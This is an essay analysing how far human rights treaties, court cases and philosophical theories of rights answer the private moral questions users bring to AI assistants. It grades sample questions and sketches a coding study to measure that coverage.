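Under the Committee's reading, a state must give effect to civil and political rights immediately and cannot use economic difficulty as an excuse for not doing so. But the companion Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights generally requires states to make progress on rights such as health care and education with the resources they have.

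The husband has none of these duties. National law binds him, and it may make intercepting messages a crime. If his country has no such law, the country may have broken the treaty. He has broken no law, but most people would still think he had done something wrong.

The Covenant mentions the duties of individuals in a few places. The preamble recognises that each person has duties to other individuals and to the community, and a responsibility to strive for the observance of the rights in the Covenant. Article 24 gives children a right to protection "on the part of his family, society and the State". But the Committee hears complaints only against states, so nobody can bring one against a family.

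### The Universal Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 as a common standard for all nations. It is not a treaty, so states did not have to ratify it. Six of its articles come closest to private life.

| Article | Content | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood | Everyone |
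| 12 | No arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence, and no attacks on honour and reputation | The law must protect people; the article names nobody else |
| 16 | Adults may marry and found a family, with the free and full consent of both spouses and equal rights during marriage and at its end | Society and the state must protect the family |
| 23 | Free choice of work, fair conditions, equal pay for equal work, pay that supports a dignified life, and trade unions | The article names nobody |
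| 29 | Everyone has duties to the community; laws may limit rights to protect the rights of others, morality, public order and the general welfare | Everyone, and states as lawmakers |
| 30 | Nothing in the Declaration gives anyone a right to destroy the rights in it | States, groups and persons |

Article 1 is the plainest rule about how individuals should treat each other, but it is very general. Whether a man who refuses to lend his friend £2,000 is acting in a spirit of brotherhood depends on what the money is for and how much he has.

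Under Article 29, people owe duties to "the community", not to a spouse, a parent or a colleague, and the article does not list those duties. According to Scoop's *30 Articles of the UDHR*, the Belgian delegate Fernand Dehousse thought the article's first paragraph established "a sort of contract between the individual and community". The article on duties came second in an earlier draft, but the drafters moved it near the end after the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, argued that limits on rights should not come before the rights themselves.

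Article 30 limits how people may use the Declaration. It stops anyone from citing freedom of association to defend a movement that aims to strip a minority of the vote. It does not impose a general duty on each person to respect every right in the Declaration, although readers sometimes think it does.

The Declaration's articles on marriage and work apply to private relationships because spouses hold equal rights in relation to each other, and an employer normally pays the wages. But the Declaration leaves open how far these rights extend beyond legal status. Spouses with equal rights to property, divorce and custody may still disagree about who gives up a career when a baby is born.

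### Marriage and children

The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (1979) goes further than any other treaty in regulating relations between men and women. Article 2(e) requires states to take all appropriate measures to eliminate discrimination against women "by any person, organization or ...". The state must therefore deal with a landlord who refuses to let flats to single women, even if no official was involved in the refusal.

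Article 16 also requires states to ensure that men and women have the same rights and responsibilities during marriage, as parents and when a marriage ends. Spouses must have the same rights to choose a profession, to own and manage property, and to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. If one spouse wants a third child and the other doesn't, both have the same right to decide, and the article provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

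Article 5 extends to habits and beliefs. States must take measures to change "social and cultural patterns of conduct" in order to eliminate practices based on the inferiority of either sex or on stereotyped roles, and must ensure that family education teaches that men and women share responsibility for bringing up children. A government could work towards this with school lessons or parental leave that fathers can take. A couple in which the wife does all the cooking does not violate Article 5, but the state may still have to examine why so many couples divide the work that way.

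Article 15 of the convention has an unusually direct effect on private agreements, because it commits states to treating as void any contract that aims to restrict women's legal capacity. For example, a husband could not enforce a marriage contract in which his wife gave up the right to sign contracts without his permission.

Parents come closer than spouses to having duties under a treaty. Article 18 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) gives parents or guardians "the primary responsibility" for a child's upbringing and adds that the child's best interests "will be their basic concern". But the article opens by requiring states to use their best efforts to ensure recognition that both parents share this responsibility. The convention also generally uses "shall" for what states must do, but "will" for the parents' concern, which sounds more like an expectation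 than a command.

Other articles divide authority over the child between the parents and the state:

- Under Article 5, states must respect the right and duty of parents to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". A parent may therefore decide much more for a four-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old.
- Under Article 12, a child who can form views has the right to express them in all matters affecting the child, and to have them given weight according to age and maturity. States must assure this right, and must in particular give the child a hearing in court and administrative proceedings.
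- Article 16 protects the child's privacy and correspondence in almost the same words as the Covenant uses for everyone.
- Under Article 19, states must protect children from violence, neglect and exploitation while in the care of their parents or anyone else.

Article 19 is the strictest of these towards parents. The state may have to investigate them and, under Article 9, can remove the child if the competent authorities find, subject to judicial review, that this is necessary for the child's best interests. Below that threshold, parents have a good deal of freedom. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" for courts, legislators, administrators and welfare institutions. It does not list parents. A father who moves his family to another city for a better job has no duty under Article 3 to prove that the move is best for his daughter, though a court deciding where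 she should live after a divorce would have to consider her interests.

### Employers and companies

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments negotiate labour standards with representatives of employers and workers. Its treaties deal with relations between private people more closely than most human rights treaties do, because most jobs involve a private employer. The ILO's *Violence and Harassment Convention, 2019 (No. 190)* defines violence and harassment as "unacceptable behaviours and practices", or threats of them, that are meant to cause, do cause or are likely to cause physical, psychological, sexual or economic harm. A single incident can be enough.

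Under Article 3, the definition covers conduct beyond the employer's premises, including on business trips, at work-related social events, during commutes and in messages sent for work. Article 2 protects interns, volunteers, job applicants and people who have been dismissed, as well as managers who exercise an employer's authority. A supervisor whose team mocks him every night in a work group chat could therefore be a victim.

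According to the preamble, "all actors in the world of work" must refrain from violence and harassment. The binding articles, however, place the duties on states, which must prohibit such conduct by law (Article 7) and require employers to take preventive steps, such as a workplace policy and training, in proportion to the control they have (Article 9). A colleague who harasses an intern therefore breaks the national law that the treaty requires, but does not breach the treaty.

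The definition leaves national lawmakers to decide much of what counts as "unacceptable". Harsh criticism of someone's sales figures can cause psychological harm without being harassment, and the definition gives no test for distinguishing such criticism from harassment. Conduct can, however, meet the definition because of its likely effects, even if nobody meant to cause harm.

Companies also have responsibilities under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The text describes states as "the primary duty-bearers" and gives them a duty to protect people from abuse by business. Companies have a "responsibility to respect" human rights. The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because the principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. This responsibility still goes beyond obeying national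 law, so a company should not use forced labour even where it goes unpunished.

Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm and should try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through suppliers and other business partners. Suppose a chocolate maker learns that one of its suppliers buys cocoa from farms that use child labour. Under Principle 19, it should use whatever leverage it has over the supplier and look for ways to get more. If nothing works, it should consider ending the contract, and whether doing so would make things worse for the children.

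The responsibility applies to every business, including a bakery with six staff, although a small firm can meet it with less paperwork. It covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two Covenants and the ILO's basic standards. But the principles apply to the enterprise, so a shift manager deciding whether to give the last free weekend to a new father or to someone with a sick mother will find little in them beyond a ban on discrimination.

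### Horizontal effect in court

In *Lüth and Elfes*, Stein contrasts horizontal application, in which private citizens enforce rights against each other, with vertical application against the state. The case that established horizontal application in Germany began in 1950, when Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor went to a civil court, which ordered Lüth to stop under a rule of private law that makes people liable for intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals.

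Lüth complained that the order violated his freedom of speech. The difficulty was that his opponents were film companies, which the constitution did not require to respect anyone's speech. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 January 1958* (1958) overcame this by holding that basic rights, though primarily a defence against the state, also express an objective order of values that applies to all areas of law, and that private law indirectly reflects the content of these rights.

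A civil judge deciding what "good morals" means must therefore take freedom of speech into account. If the judge ignores it, the judgment itself violates the right, because courts are part of the state. The Constitutional Court decided that Lüth had been speaking on a matter of public importance and ruled in his favor.

This is called indirect horizontal effect. The court reinterpreted the private law that governed the film companies' dispute with Lüth, and the companies lost under it, but they did not acquire a constitutional duty to tolerate criticism. Some constitutions go further. Under section 8 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, a right can bind private persons directly where the nature of the right and the duty makes that suitable.

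Indirect effect requires a legal rule for the judge to interpret. If Lüth's sister had refused to invite him to dinner because of the boycott, no provision of private law would have applied to her refusal, so a judge would have had no rule to interpret in light of his freedom of speech.

Rights can also gain horizontal effect through gaps in the law. *X and Y v. the Netherlands*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1985, concerned a sixteen-year-old girl with a mental disability. The son-in-law of the director of the private home where she lived had sexually assaulted her. Her father went to the police, but Dutch law required a victim of sixteen or over to make the complaint herself, and she was unable to. The prosecutor took no action, and an appeal court found that nobody could complain on her behalf.

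The girl and her father brought a case against the Netherlands under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The Dutch government pointed out that she could still sue the man for damages. The court held that civil damages were not enough for an attack of this kind, which called for the deterrent of criminal law. It accepted that Article 8 mainly protects people from public authorities, but found that states may also have to secure respect for private life between individuals. The Netherlands had violated the girl's right by leaving a gap in its criminal law. The court ordered the state to compensate her but made no order against her attacker, who was not a party to the case.

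States can also fail when the law is adequate but officials don't use it. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), a man had repeatedly attacked his wife and her mother. The authorities knew but dropped several prosecutions after the women withdrew their complaints. He eventually shot the mother dead. The court held Turkey responsible for failing to protect both women, and rejected the argument that the state had been right to stay out of a family matter.

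These cases show that human rights law also covers wrongs people commit against each other in private, but that such a wrong usually has to be serious before an international court will require a state to punish it. The court in *X and Y* stressed that essential aspects of private life were at stake, and it left states some choice about how to protect people in less serious cases.

### Texts that give individuals duties

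International law directly prohibits individuals from committing the gravest crimes, and a person who commits genocide or crimes against humanity can be tried before the International Criminal Court. These crimes have little to do with family life, but a few human rights texts also list everyday duties for individuals.

The states of the Americas adopted the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man in Bogotá several months before the Universal Declaration. It includes ten articles on duties. People must vote, obey the law, pay taxes and work, as far as they are able. Under Article 30, parents must support, educate and protect their minor children, and children must "honor their parents always" and support them when they need it. The article makes no exception for parents who abandoned or beat their children.

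The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 is a binding treaty whose duties also cover family life. Article 27 gives individuals duties to their family, society, the state and the international community, and requires them to exercise their rights with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and the common interest. Article 28 requires them to treat others without discrimination and to promote mutual respect and tolerance. Article 29 requires them to work for the cohesion of the family, to respect their parents at all times and to maintain them in case of need.

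A grown son who leaves his mother without food clearly breaches his duty under Article 29. Whether he may put her in a care home is harder to say, because "respect" and "maintain" are compatible with many arrangements. Either way, she could not take him to the African Commission or the African Court, which hear complaints only against states. She would need a national law that lets parents claim support from their children.

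Critics of the Charter worry that governments could use these duties against their citizens. Article 29 also requires people not to compromise the security of the state and to strengthen national solidarity, and an official could easily accuse a journalist of breaching either duty. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua defended the duties in a 1995 article on what he called the Charter's African cultural fingerprint. He argued that they reflect older African ideas of the person as a member of a community, and that people should read them mainly as a call for solidarity. Both views may be right, since a government that wants to silence people can misuse a duty that expresses a decent ideal.

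In 1997 the InterAction Council, a group of former heads of state and government that included Helmut Schmidt of West Germany, proposed a Universal Declaration of Human Responsibilities that set out everyone's duties in 19 articles. The theologian Hans Küng did much of the drafting. The council wanted the United Nations to adopt the declaration in 1998, the fiftieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the General Assembly never did.

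The draft covered the matters that the treaties leave out. Under Article 12, everyone has a responsibility to speak and act truthfully, although "no one is obliged to tell all the truth to everyone all the time". Article 13 holds doctors, lawyers and other professionals to the same general ethical standards as everyone else. Article 16 makes sexual partners responsible for each other's well-being, and under Article 17 marriage requires "love, loyalty and forgiveness".

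Amnesty International opposed the draft in *Muddying the Waters* (1998), denying that it was a complement to human rights. The main fear was that governments would treat rights as a reward for good behaviour, so that a prisoner could lose the right to a fair trial for having been a bad citizen. Schmidt and Küng did not intend this, and Article 19 ruled out reading the draft as permission to destroy rights, but a government looking for an excuse might ignore that article.

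Press organisations objected to Article 14, which called on the media to use their freedom "with responsibility and discretion" and to avoid sensational reporting. In many countries, the press reports on the same officials who would decide what counts as sensational.

Another problem is that the law can't enforce some kinds of duty. A state can punish theft and order a father to pay for his child's food, but it can't order a wife to forgive her husband, and it shouldn't try. Supporters of the draft could reply that it was a moral appeal and not a legal code. That answers the worry about enforcement, but the draft's authority would then depend on whether people found its moral claims convincing.

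### Everyone, or mainly institutions

Reading a treaty is enough to settle whom it legally binds, but philosophers disagree about whom human rights bind morally, independently of any treaty.

On one view, human rights bind everyone. In *On Human Rights* (2008), James Griffin bases them on "normative agency", the capacity to form an idea of a worthwhile life and to pursue it. A husband who locks his wife in the house attacks this capacity, just as a government does when it imprisons her without trial. John Tasioulas reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Nature of Human Rights* (2012), where he holds that people have human rights simply because they are human, and that these rights rest on universal interests and the equal moral status of all people. On this view, states are often best placed to protect these interests, but the idea of a human right does not limit the duties to states.

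Thomas Pogge defends an institutional view of human rights in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), treating them mainly as claims on how a society organises itself. On this view, a government that arbitrarily confiscates a woman's car violates her human rights, while a thief who takes it wrongs her without violating them. Individuals still have duties, because citizens who help uphold unjust institutions share responsibility for the results unless they make reasonable efforts to reform those institutions or protect the victims.

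In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), Charles Beitz starts from international practice instead. He describes human rights as protections for urgent interests against the standard threats people face in a world divided into states. They apply first to governments, and if a government fails to honour them, other countries and international bodies have a reason to act. This account fits the treaties well and explains why diplomats raise torture but not adultery, even though adultery may cause more misery in a given year.

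The institutional view does not easily account for private slavery. If a gang holds farm workers captive in a region that no government controls, there may be no official to blame, yet it seems wrong to deny that the gang is violating the workers' human rights. Pogge can reply that the gang is guilty of a terrible crime under ordinary morality, and that institutions elsewhere may share the blame for leaving the region lawless. He can then condemn the gang just as strongly, but on his view whether the workers' human rights are violated depends on people far away instead of on the gang.

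The view that human rights bind everyone has the opposite difficulty, because it may count too many wrongs as human rights violations. Suppose a man tells his wife for ten years that he wants children when he has already decided against them. He has seriously interfered with her ability to plan her life, which is what Griffin thinks human rights protect. Griffin can answer that human rights secure only the minimum a person needs to be an agent, and that she still has it. He would then have to say where that minimum lies, and how long such a lie must last before it leaves her below it.

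The treaties are compatible with both Tasioulas's view and Beitz's. Tasioulas can treat them as one way of putting moral rights into practice, one that places duties on states because states have courts and police. Beitz can treat the same texts as the best evidence of what human rights are. Griffin defers to the treaties less than either does, since he argues that some of the rights on the official lists are not human rights.

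Most private cruelty is wrong on both views, but they differ over whether it violates human rights or some other part of morality. If Griffin or Tasioulas is correct, a woman who finds the spying program on her phone could tell her husband that he has violated her human rights. If Pogge or Beitz is correct, she would do better to accuse him of betraying her trust, and to keep the charge of a human rights violation for the police officer who refuses to write down her complaint.

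## Which of these questions the instruments answer

A woman whose employer keeps her passport so that she can't quit might ask an assistant whether he may do that. Under human rights instruments, the answer is no, because they ban forced labour. If she later asks whether to invite him to her wedding, the instruments don't contain an answer. Many questions fall between these two.

### Four grades of coverage

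- An instrument settles a question if it leaves only one acceptable answer, as with the passport.
- It limits the answers if it rules out at least one that the person might seriously consider, but leaves others open. Parents who are divorcing may not ignore their son's views about where he will live, but several arrangements could respect them.
- It only names the interest at stake if it protects something the question is about without ruling out any answer. Freedom of assembly protects a man who is wondering whether to go to a march, but he may also stay at home.
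- It is silent if it does none of these things, as with the wedding invitation.

The word "seriously" matters because every right rules out something. The right not to be tortured rules out torturing a noisy neighbour, but someone who asks how to deal with one is probably not considering torture.

The grades also depend on whose duties count. In the table below, an instrument settles a private question if it requires states to forbid the conduct in question or to guarantee the asker's freedom to refuse. Most treaties place duties on states, so under a stricter rule they could be graded as settling almost nothing a private person asks, which would make narrow coverage true by definition. The table covers the Universal Declaration, the two Covenants, the conventions on women and children, and the International Labour Organization's conventions on harassment and domestic work. It also counts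 the published interpretations of UN committees, but not regional treaties.

| Question | Grade | Reason | Where careful coders could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | Settles | The Declaration and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ban slavery without exception | Probably nowhere |
| Must I accept the marriage my parents arranged? | Settles | Both spouses must consent freely and fully, so the user may refuse | If the user means "should I accept, for their sake?", the right only names an interest |
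| May I smack my child? | Settles | States must protect children from all physical violence, which the UN committee on children's rights takes to include smacking | The convention itself doesn't mention smacking, so a coder who ignores the committee might choose "limits" |
| May I pay my cleaner below the legal wage? | Settles | States must extend any minimum wage to domestic workers | Far fewer states have joined this convention than the Covenants, which require fair wages but set no figure; on the Covenants alone, "limits" |
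| May I read my teenager's messages? | Limits | The child has a right to privacy and the parents may guide the child, which rules out reading everything for no reason | A coder might hold that the privacy article restrains only the state, and choose "names the interest" |
| Should I report a colleague who harasses an intern? | Names the interest | States must protect the intern, and witnesses who report, but the witness has no duty to report | The preamble calls on everyone at work to prevent and address harassment, which might rule out doing nothing |
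| Do I owe care to a father who neglected me? | Names the interest | The father has a right to security in old age, but the Declaration doesn't require his children to provide it | The African Charter requires people to maintain needy parents and makes no exception for neglect |
| Should I take a job abroad? | Names the interest | The rights to leave a country and to choose one's work protect the user's choice either way | If the user would leave a small child behind, the child's rights might limit the answers |
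| Should I tell a friend her partner is cheating? | Silent | No instrument gives the friend a claim to be told | A coder might cite the partner's privacy and choose "names the interest" |
| Should I backdate a document for my boss? | Silent | No instrument on the list contains a general duty of honesty | If the false date would cost a worker her pay, "limits" |
| How do I apologise? | Silent | The instruments deal with remedies for violations, not with apologies between friends | Probably nowhere |
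| Should I stop eating meat? | Silent | Animals hold no rights under these instruments | If the user is worried about the climate, a coder might cite the right to a healthy environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised in 2022 |

The twelve questions illustrate how the grades work. Nobody knows how often people ask each one, so the list can't show what percentage of people's moral questions the instruments answer.

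The private questions that the instruments settle are all about how a stronger party may treat a weaker one: parents and a daughter who doesn't want to marry, an adult and a small child, an employer and a cleaner. The instruments settle much less between people who are roughly equal, such as two friends or two colleagues.

Small changes in wording can also change the grade. The instruments answer "Must I accept the marriage?" because it is about what the parents can demand. They may not answer "Should I accept it?", which could come from a woman who knows she is free to refuse, likes the man well enough, and doesn't want to hurt her mother.

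### The argument for narrow coverage

These examples suggest a general argument:

1. Human rights instruments bind mainly states.
2. Most moral questions in conversation logs ask what a private person should do.
3. Rules for states seldom settle what a private person should do.

If all three premises are true, the instruments answer few of the moral questions in the logs. The argument fails without the third premise, because a rule for states can imply an answer for individuals, as the ban on slavery does.

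The first premise is the most secure. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* (2003) describes human rights as "addressed primarily to governments". In *Justice without Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill goes further, arguing that even the two Covenants do not give states all the duties that would make the rights real. She argues that they mostly give states second-order duties, which are duties to ensure that others have duties and carry them out. For example, a state that has promised to realise the right to health must build a system in which particular nurses and doctors have to treat particular patients. The Covenant does not specify which nurse must treat whom, so a nurse can't use it to decide whether to stay on after her shift.

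The evidence for the second premise is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's guidance study included only conversations about what users themselves should do. It therefore can't show what share of all moral questions is private. Public questions do occur in the logs. Users asked Claude to analyse controversial historical events often enough for Huang and colleagues to report which values it stressed in those conversations. Students writing essays could add many more public questions.

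The conclusion may hold even if public questions are common, since the instruments leave many of those open too, such as how much tax the rich should pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that the instruments settle 15% of public questions and 3% of private ones. If a fifth of moral questions are public, the instruments settle 5.4% of all moral questions. If two-fifths are public, they settle 7.8%. Doubling the share of public questions adds only 2.4 percentage points, so the result depends more on what share of public questions the instruments settle than on how common those questions are.

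The third premise needs a philosophical defence. Waldron and O'Neill each provide part of it.

### Why a right to act leaves the question open

A nurse in Manila has an offer from a hospital in Leeds, but her father is dying. Under the Declaration she has a right to leave her country, and nobody may force her to go. She has grounds for complaint if an official stops her at the airport without good reason, but the right to leave doesn't settle whether she should take the job.

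The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, lists Waldron's examples: a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings, a campaigner who manipulates simple-minded voters, an athlete who competes in a racially segregated event, and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. All of them seem to act wrongly, yet it also seems that nobody may stop them.

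This is a contradiction only if having a right to do something makes it right to do it. Waldron treats the right as a claim that other people not interfere. SMU's *Understanding Rights in a Moral Context* illustrates the difference with Smith, who may have a right that nobody stop her from giving her car to Jones even though she is obliged to give it to Black. According to course notes from Pomona College, Waldron thinks a right gives its holder permission to act but not a reason to. The word "permission" could mislead, since Smith does wrong if she gives the car to Jones.

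Waldron thinks people must have some rights to do wrong, because rights protect whole areas of choice, such as what to say or whom to associate with. People shape their lives through these choices, and any area worth protecting will include some wrong acts. Wright points out that this doesn't explain why we shouldn't judge each act separately. If the right exists to help people direct their own lives, we could withdraw protection from joining a racist group, which probably helps nobody do that. Wright's answer is that people who interfere in others' lives are biased and often mistaken, so a general rule against interference does more for autonomy than judging each case would.

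Other philosophers have disputed whether these rights exist:

- Herstein (2012), in *Defending the right to do wrong*, supports Waldron, arguing that an autonomous life requires some protected choice to violate one's own obligations.
- Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, disagrees, because people can make significant moral choices among permitted acts, some of which are better than others.
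- Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, would limit the protection to acts on which reasonable people disagree, which might exclude the segregated race.

The argument about coverage doesn't depend on which view is correct. If Bolinger is correct, the nurse may be choosing between two permitted options, one of which may still be better or kinder. If Callaghan is correct, the right protects her because reasonable people disagree about such choices, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement. Waldron's examples are useful because they make the difference between having a right and acting well clear, but all these views allow for that difference.

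William Galston replied to Waldron in 1983 that Waldron's thesis could cover only wrongs that don't violate other people's rights, and *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) takes the same position. A father can't defend beating his son by citing his right to family life. Waldron's argument therefore helps with questions in which the user holds the right, such as whether to take the job abroad, but not much with those in which the right belongs to the person the user might harm.

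### Duties that match no right

O'Neill argues that many duties have no corresponding right. Older European ethics distinguished perfect duties, which a particular person could claim, from imperfect ones, such as beneficence, courage and loyalty. Suppose a user has one free evening a week and three friends in trouble. He ought to help one of them, but none has a right to his help that evening. O'Neill says such duties become "invisible" to anyone who starts from rights and works out duties by asking what each right requires.

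In a comment for the Judicial Power Project, O'Neill writes that, besides generosity, the human rights instruments omit some perfect duties, such as duties of fairness, that no individual can claim. The judge of a village baking contest has a strict duty to hold every cake to the same standard, but a baker who came fourth could not sensibly cite the Universal Declaration.

The instruments are also better at answering questions about what others may do to the user than questions about what the user should do. O'Neill (2020), in *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions*, observes that Kant's question "What ought I do?" is asked by the person who has to act, whereas discussions of human rights mostly begin with the person affected. Users who ask for personal guidance are usually asking Kant's question. The question about the arranged marriage concerns what others may do to the user, which is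 partly why the instruments settle it.

Some private duties do match a right, such as the duty to repay a friend's loan. The older tradition that O'Neill describes recognised these special rights, which arise from particular transactions. Human rights instruments don't list them, because they list the rights everyone has simply as a person. So a duty can have no matching right in the instruments either because nobody has such a right or because the right is not a human right.

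A defender of human rights could fairly reply that the drafters never meant to cover all of morality. O'Neill can agree, since she mainly objects to the further assumption that whatever they left out is a matter of taste. She also thinks that rights may depend on duties the instruments omit, such as honesty. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University quote a similar argument, that a right to a fair trial is "mere rhetoric" unless judges and others have duties that make trials fair. If a police officer asks an assistant whether to tell the court he is certain when he isn't, the defendant's fair trial may depend on the officer's honesty.

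### Rights between private people

The police officer's question also suggests an objection to the argument. Rights do bind individuals when they work for the state or when courts and legislators extend rights to private dealings.

Some users act for the state. A prison officer who asks whether he may leave a prisoner in a freezing cell overnight as a punishment is asking about the state's own conduct, and the answer is no under the bans on torture and on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Judges, soldiers, immigration officials and teachers in public schools also act for the state, at least while they are at work. The first premise is true of these users, but the instruments still apply to them.

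For everyone else, the German and European courts have found ways to apply rights in private disputes, and O'Neill gives a moral reason to do so. She argues that duties not to coerce or injure must fall on everyone, because nobody's liberty is secure if only the government has to respect it. Human rights therefore answer the question of whether a man may lock his wife in the house, whoever has the legal duties under the treaties.

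The objection is correct about conduct this serious, and the generous rule behind the table allows for it. But the objection applies only to conduct that states must forbid or prevent. Most of the private questions in the studies of logged conversations and forum posts seem to be about milder matters that no government has to legislate on, such as whether to lend money to a brother or how to answer a curt email. This impression could be wrong if people doing serious harm describe it mildly, as an abusive husband well might.

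### Dignity and equality

Another objection is that the instruments might cover far more than their individual articles suggest, because the ideas behind the listed rights apply more widely. Under Article 1 of the Declaration, people are equal in dignity, and dignity is at stake in how a son speaks to his mother as well as in how police treat a suspect.

Dignity applies that widely, but it rarely determines an answer, because philosophers disagree about what it consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, Griffin thinks its only source is normative agency, while other philosophers base human rights on needs, capabilities or equal respect, and these starting points are likely to yield different results. For example, a daughter might ask whether to tell her frail father that he must stop driving. His dignity counts in favour of leaving the decision to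 him if it lies in running his own life, but in favour of telling him frankly if it lies in others treating him as an equal. Either way, she also has to consider the danger his driving poses to other people.

The principle of equality gives more definite answers. If a user with a son and a daughter asks whether to pay university fees only for the son, because he is a boy, the answer is clearly no. The Encyclopedia notes that discrimination can be deeply unfair even when it doesn't harm anyone, so the answer would be the same even if the daughter won a scholarship. This objection therefore does add some questions to those the instruments cover, particularly about how parents and employers treat people of different sexes, races or religions.

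Even equality is hard to apply to choices about whom to live near or spend time with. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tested whether language models' answers to survey questions violated the Declaration. Two of its authors classified 150 of the answers by hand. They disagreed about whether not wanting certain groups, such as drug addicts or demobilised fighters, as neighbours was a human rights violation or a personal preference, and had to ask an expert on the Declaration.

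Counting Article 1 by itself also creates a practical problem. Almost every question about another person would then involve an interest in dignity, so that grade would no longer distinguish one question from another. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by leaving out Articles 1 to 3, which it treats as the foundation for the other rights, and Articles 28 to 30, which concern how people may use those rights. This is reasonable for a test of specific rights, but it excludes the Declaration's most direct statements about how individuals should behave, so anyone who does the same will probably find fewer private questions covered.

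### Limits that leave a choice

Rights can also guide an answer without determining it. The Encyclopedia quotes Henry Shue's view that human rights concern the "lower limits on tolerable human conduct", and knowing those limits can be very useful to someone whose situation is close to them.

Limits on rights answer part of the question about the teenager's messages. According to the Encyclopedia, the right to life generally outweighs the right to privacy, so a mother who has reason to fear that her daughter may kill herself can justify reading more than a mother who is merely curious. The daughter's age matters too, since her claim to privacy grows with her capacities. These points give a parent a good deal of guidance on when to look and how much to read, but they don't settle whether she should look tonight or ask her daughter first.

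Given this objection, we can conclude that the instruments seldom settle a private question, but not that they seldom help. The limits they set matter most when the user holds power over someone, such as a child, a tenant or an employee, and is considering crossing one of those limits. They matter least in a case like the nurse's, where neither option comes near a limit.

Staying within the limits set by human rights instruments is not enough to make a person's conduct good. A parent who avoids everything the instruments forbid could still be cold, unfair and dull, and an assistant that checked only for violations would have no advice for a parent who wanted to do better.

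### A study that would count covered questions

No published study seems to have sorted real conversations by what human rights instruments do for them. Researchers have mostly gone in the other direction, writing questions to match the instruments and then judging how language models reply:

- *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) turned articles of the Declaration into prompts, such as whether a given group of people should have the right to be free from slavery.
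- *UDHRBench* (2026) contains 1,124 questions covering all 30 articles. Experts labelled the 4,496 replies of four models by whether they respected the Declaration. They found that replies usually went wrong by appealing to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality, and seldom by rejecting a right outright.

Such tests can show whether a model respects rights when a question raises them, but not how often people ask such questions, because the researchers wrote every question to raise a right.

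A study of coverage would need about 400 moral questions from real conversations, with no more than one from each user. WildChat is the obvious source because people can read it and check each other's work. The earlier count found requests for advice in only 0.9% of first messages there. If moral questions are equally rare, finding 400 would mean searching about 43,500 conversations. A model could do the first search, but someone would have to check what it rejected. If it wrongly rejected just 1% of 43,000 conversations, the study would miss 430 moral questions, more than it had collected.

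The coders would then follow the same steps for each question:

1. Write the question in one sentence. If the user only asked for a draft, write down the moral choice that the draft requires.
2. List the answers that the user seems to be seriously considering.
3. Go through a fixed list of instruments and cross out every answer that an article rules out, noting the article.
4. Choose "settles" if one answer remains and "limits" if the instruments rule out some answers but leave several. If they rule out nothing, choose "names the interest" where an article protects something at stake, and otherwise "silent".
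5. Record whether the question is personal, relational, professional or public, and whether the article binds the user, the state or both.

The last step would test the second premise directly and let readers who prefer the strict rule recalculate the result using only the duties that bind the user. The codebook would have to state in advance whether committee interpretations, regional treaties and Article 1 count, because each choice changes a grade in the table.

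Two people with some training in human rights law should grade all 400 questions separately, after practising on others, and an expert should decide the cases on which they differ. Reporting how often they agreed isn't enough, because they would agree often by luck. Suppose each coder marks 5% of questions as settled. Even if they did so at random, they would agree on about 90.5% of questions, mostly that a question was not settled. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

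κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 95% of the questions, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, which is mediocre. Each coder would have marked 20 questions as settled, but they would have only ten of those in common. *UDHRBench* reports a high kappa of 0.801 among its experts, but they were judging replies to questions that plainly involved rights. Agreement on questions about a curt email or a neglectful father would probably be lower.

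Sampling adds uncertainty. If the final count is 20 settled questions out of 400, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard method for proportions) of about 3% to 8%. With 1,600 questions and the same share, the interval would narrow to roughly 4% to 6%. It accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. If one coder marked 20 of the 400 questions as settled and the other marked 40, their estimates would be 5% and 10%, and collecting more conversations would not resolve their disagreement.

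A sample of 400 would also give only rough estimates for each type of question. If 40 of the questions were public and the instruments settled ten of those, the true share of public questions they settle could be anywhere from 14% to 40%. To narrow that range, the researchers could collect extra public questions and then give each one less weight in the overall figure. This would be worthwhile because the instruments probably settle public questions most often.

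## How far rights coverage matches moral agreement

Human rights instruments can leave out answers that people agree on and settle questions that people disagree about. The table gives a question for each combination of agreement and coverage.

| | People mostly agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments settle the question or limit the answers | Should slavery be legal? | Should the state execute murderers? |
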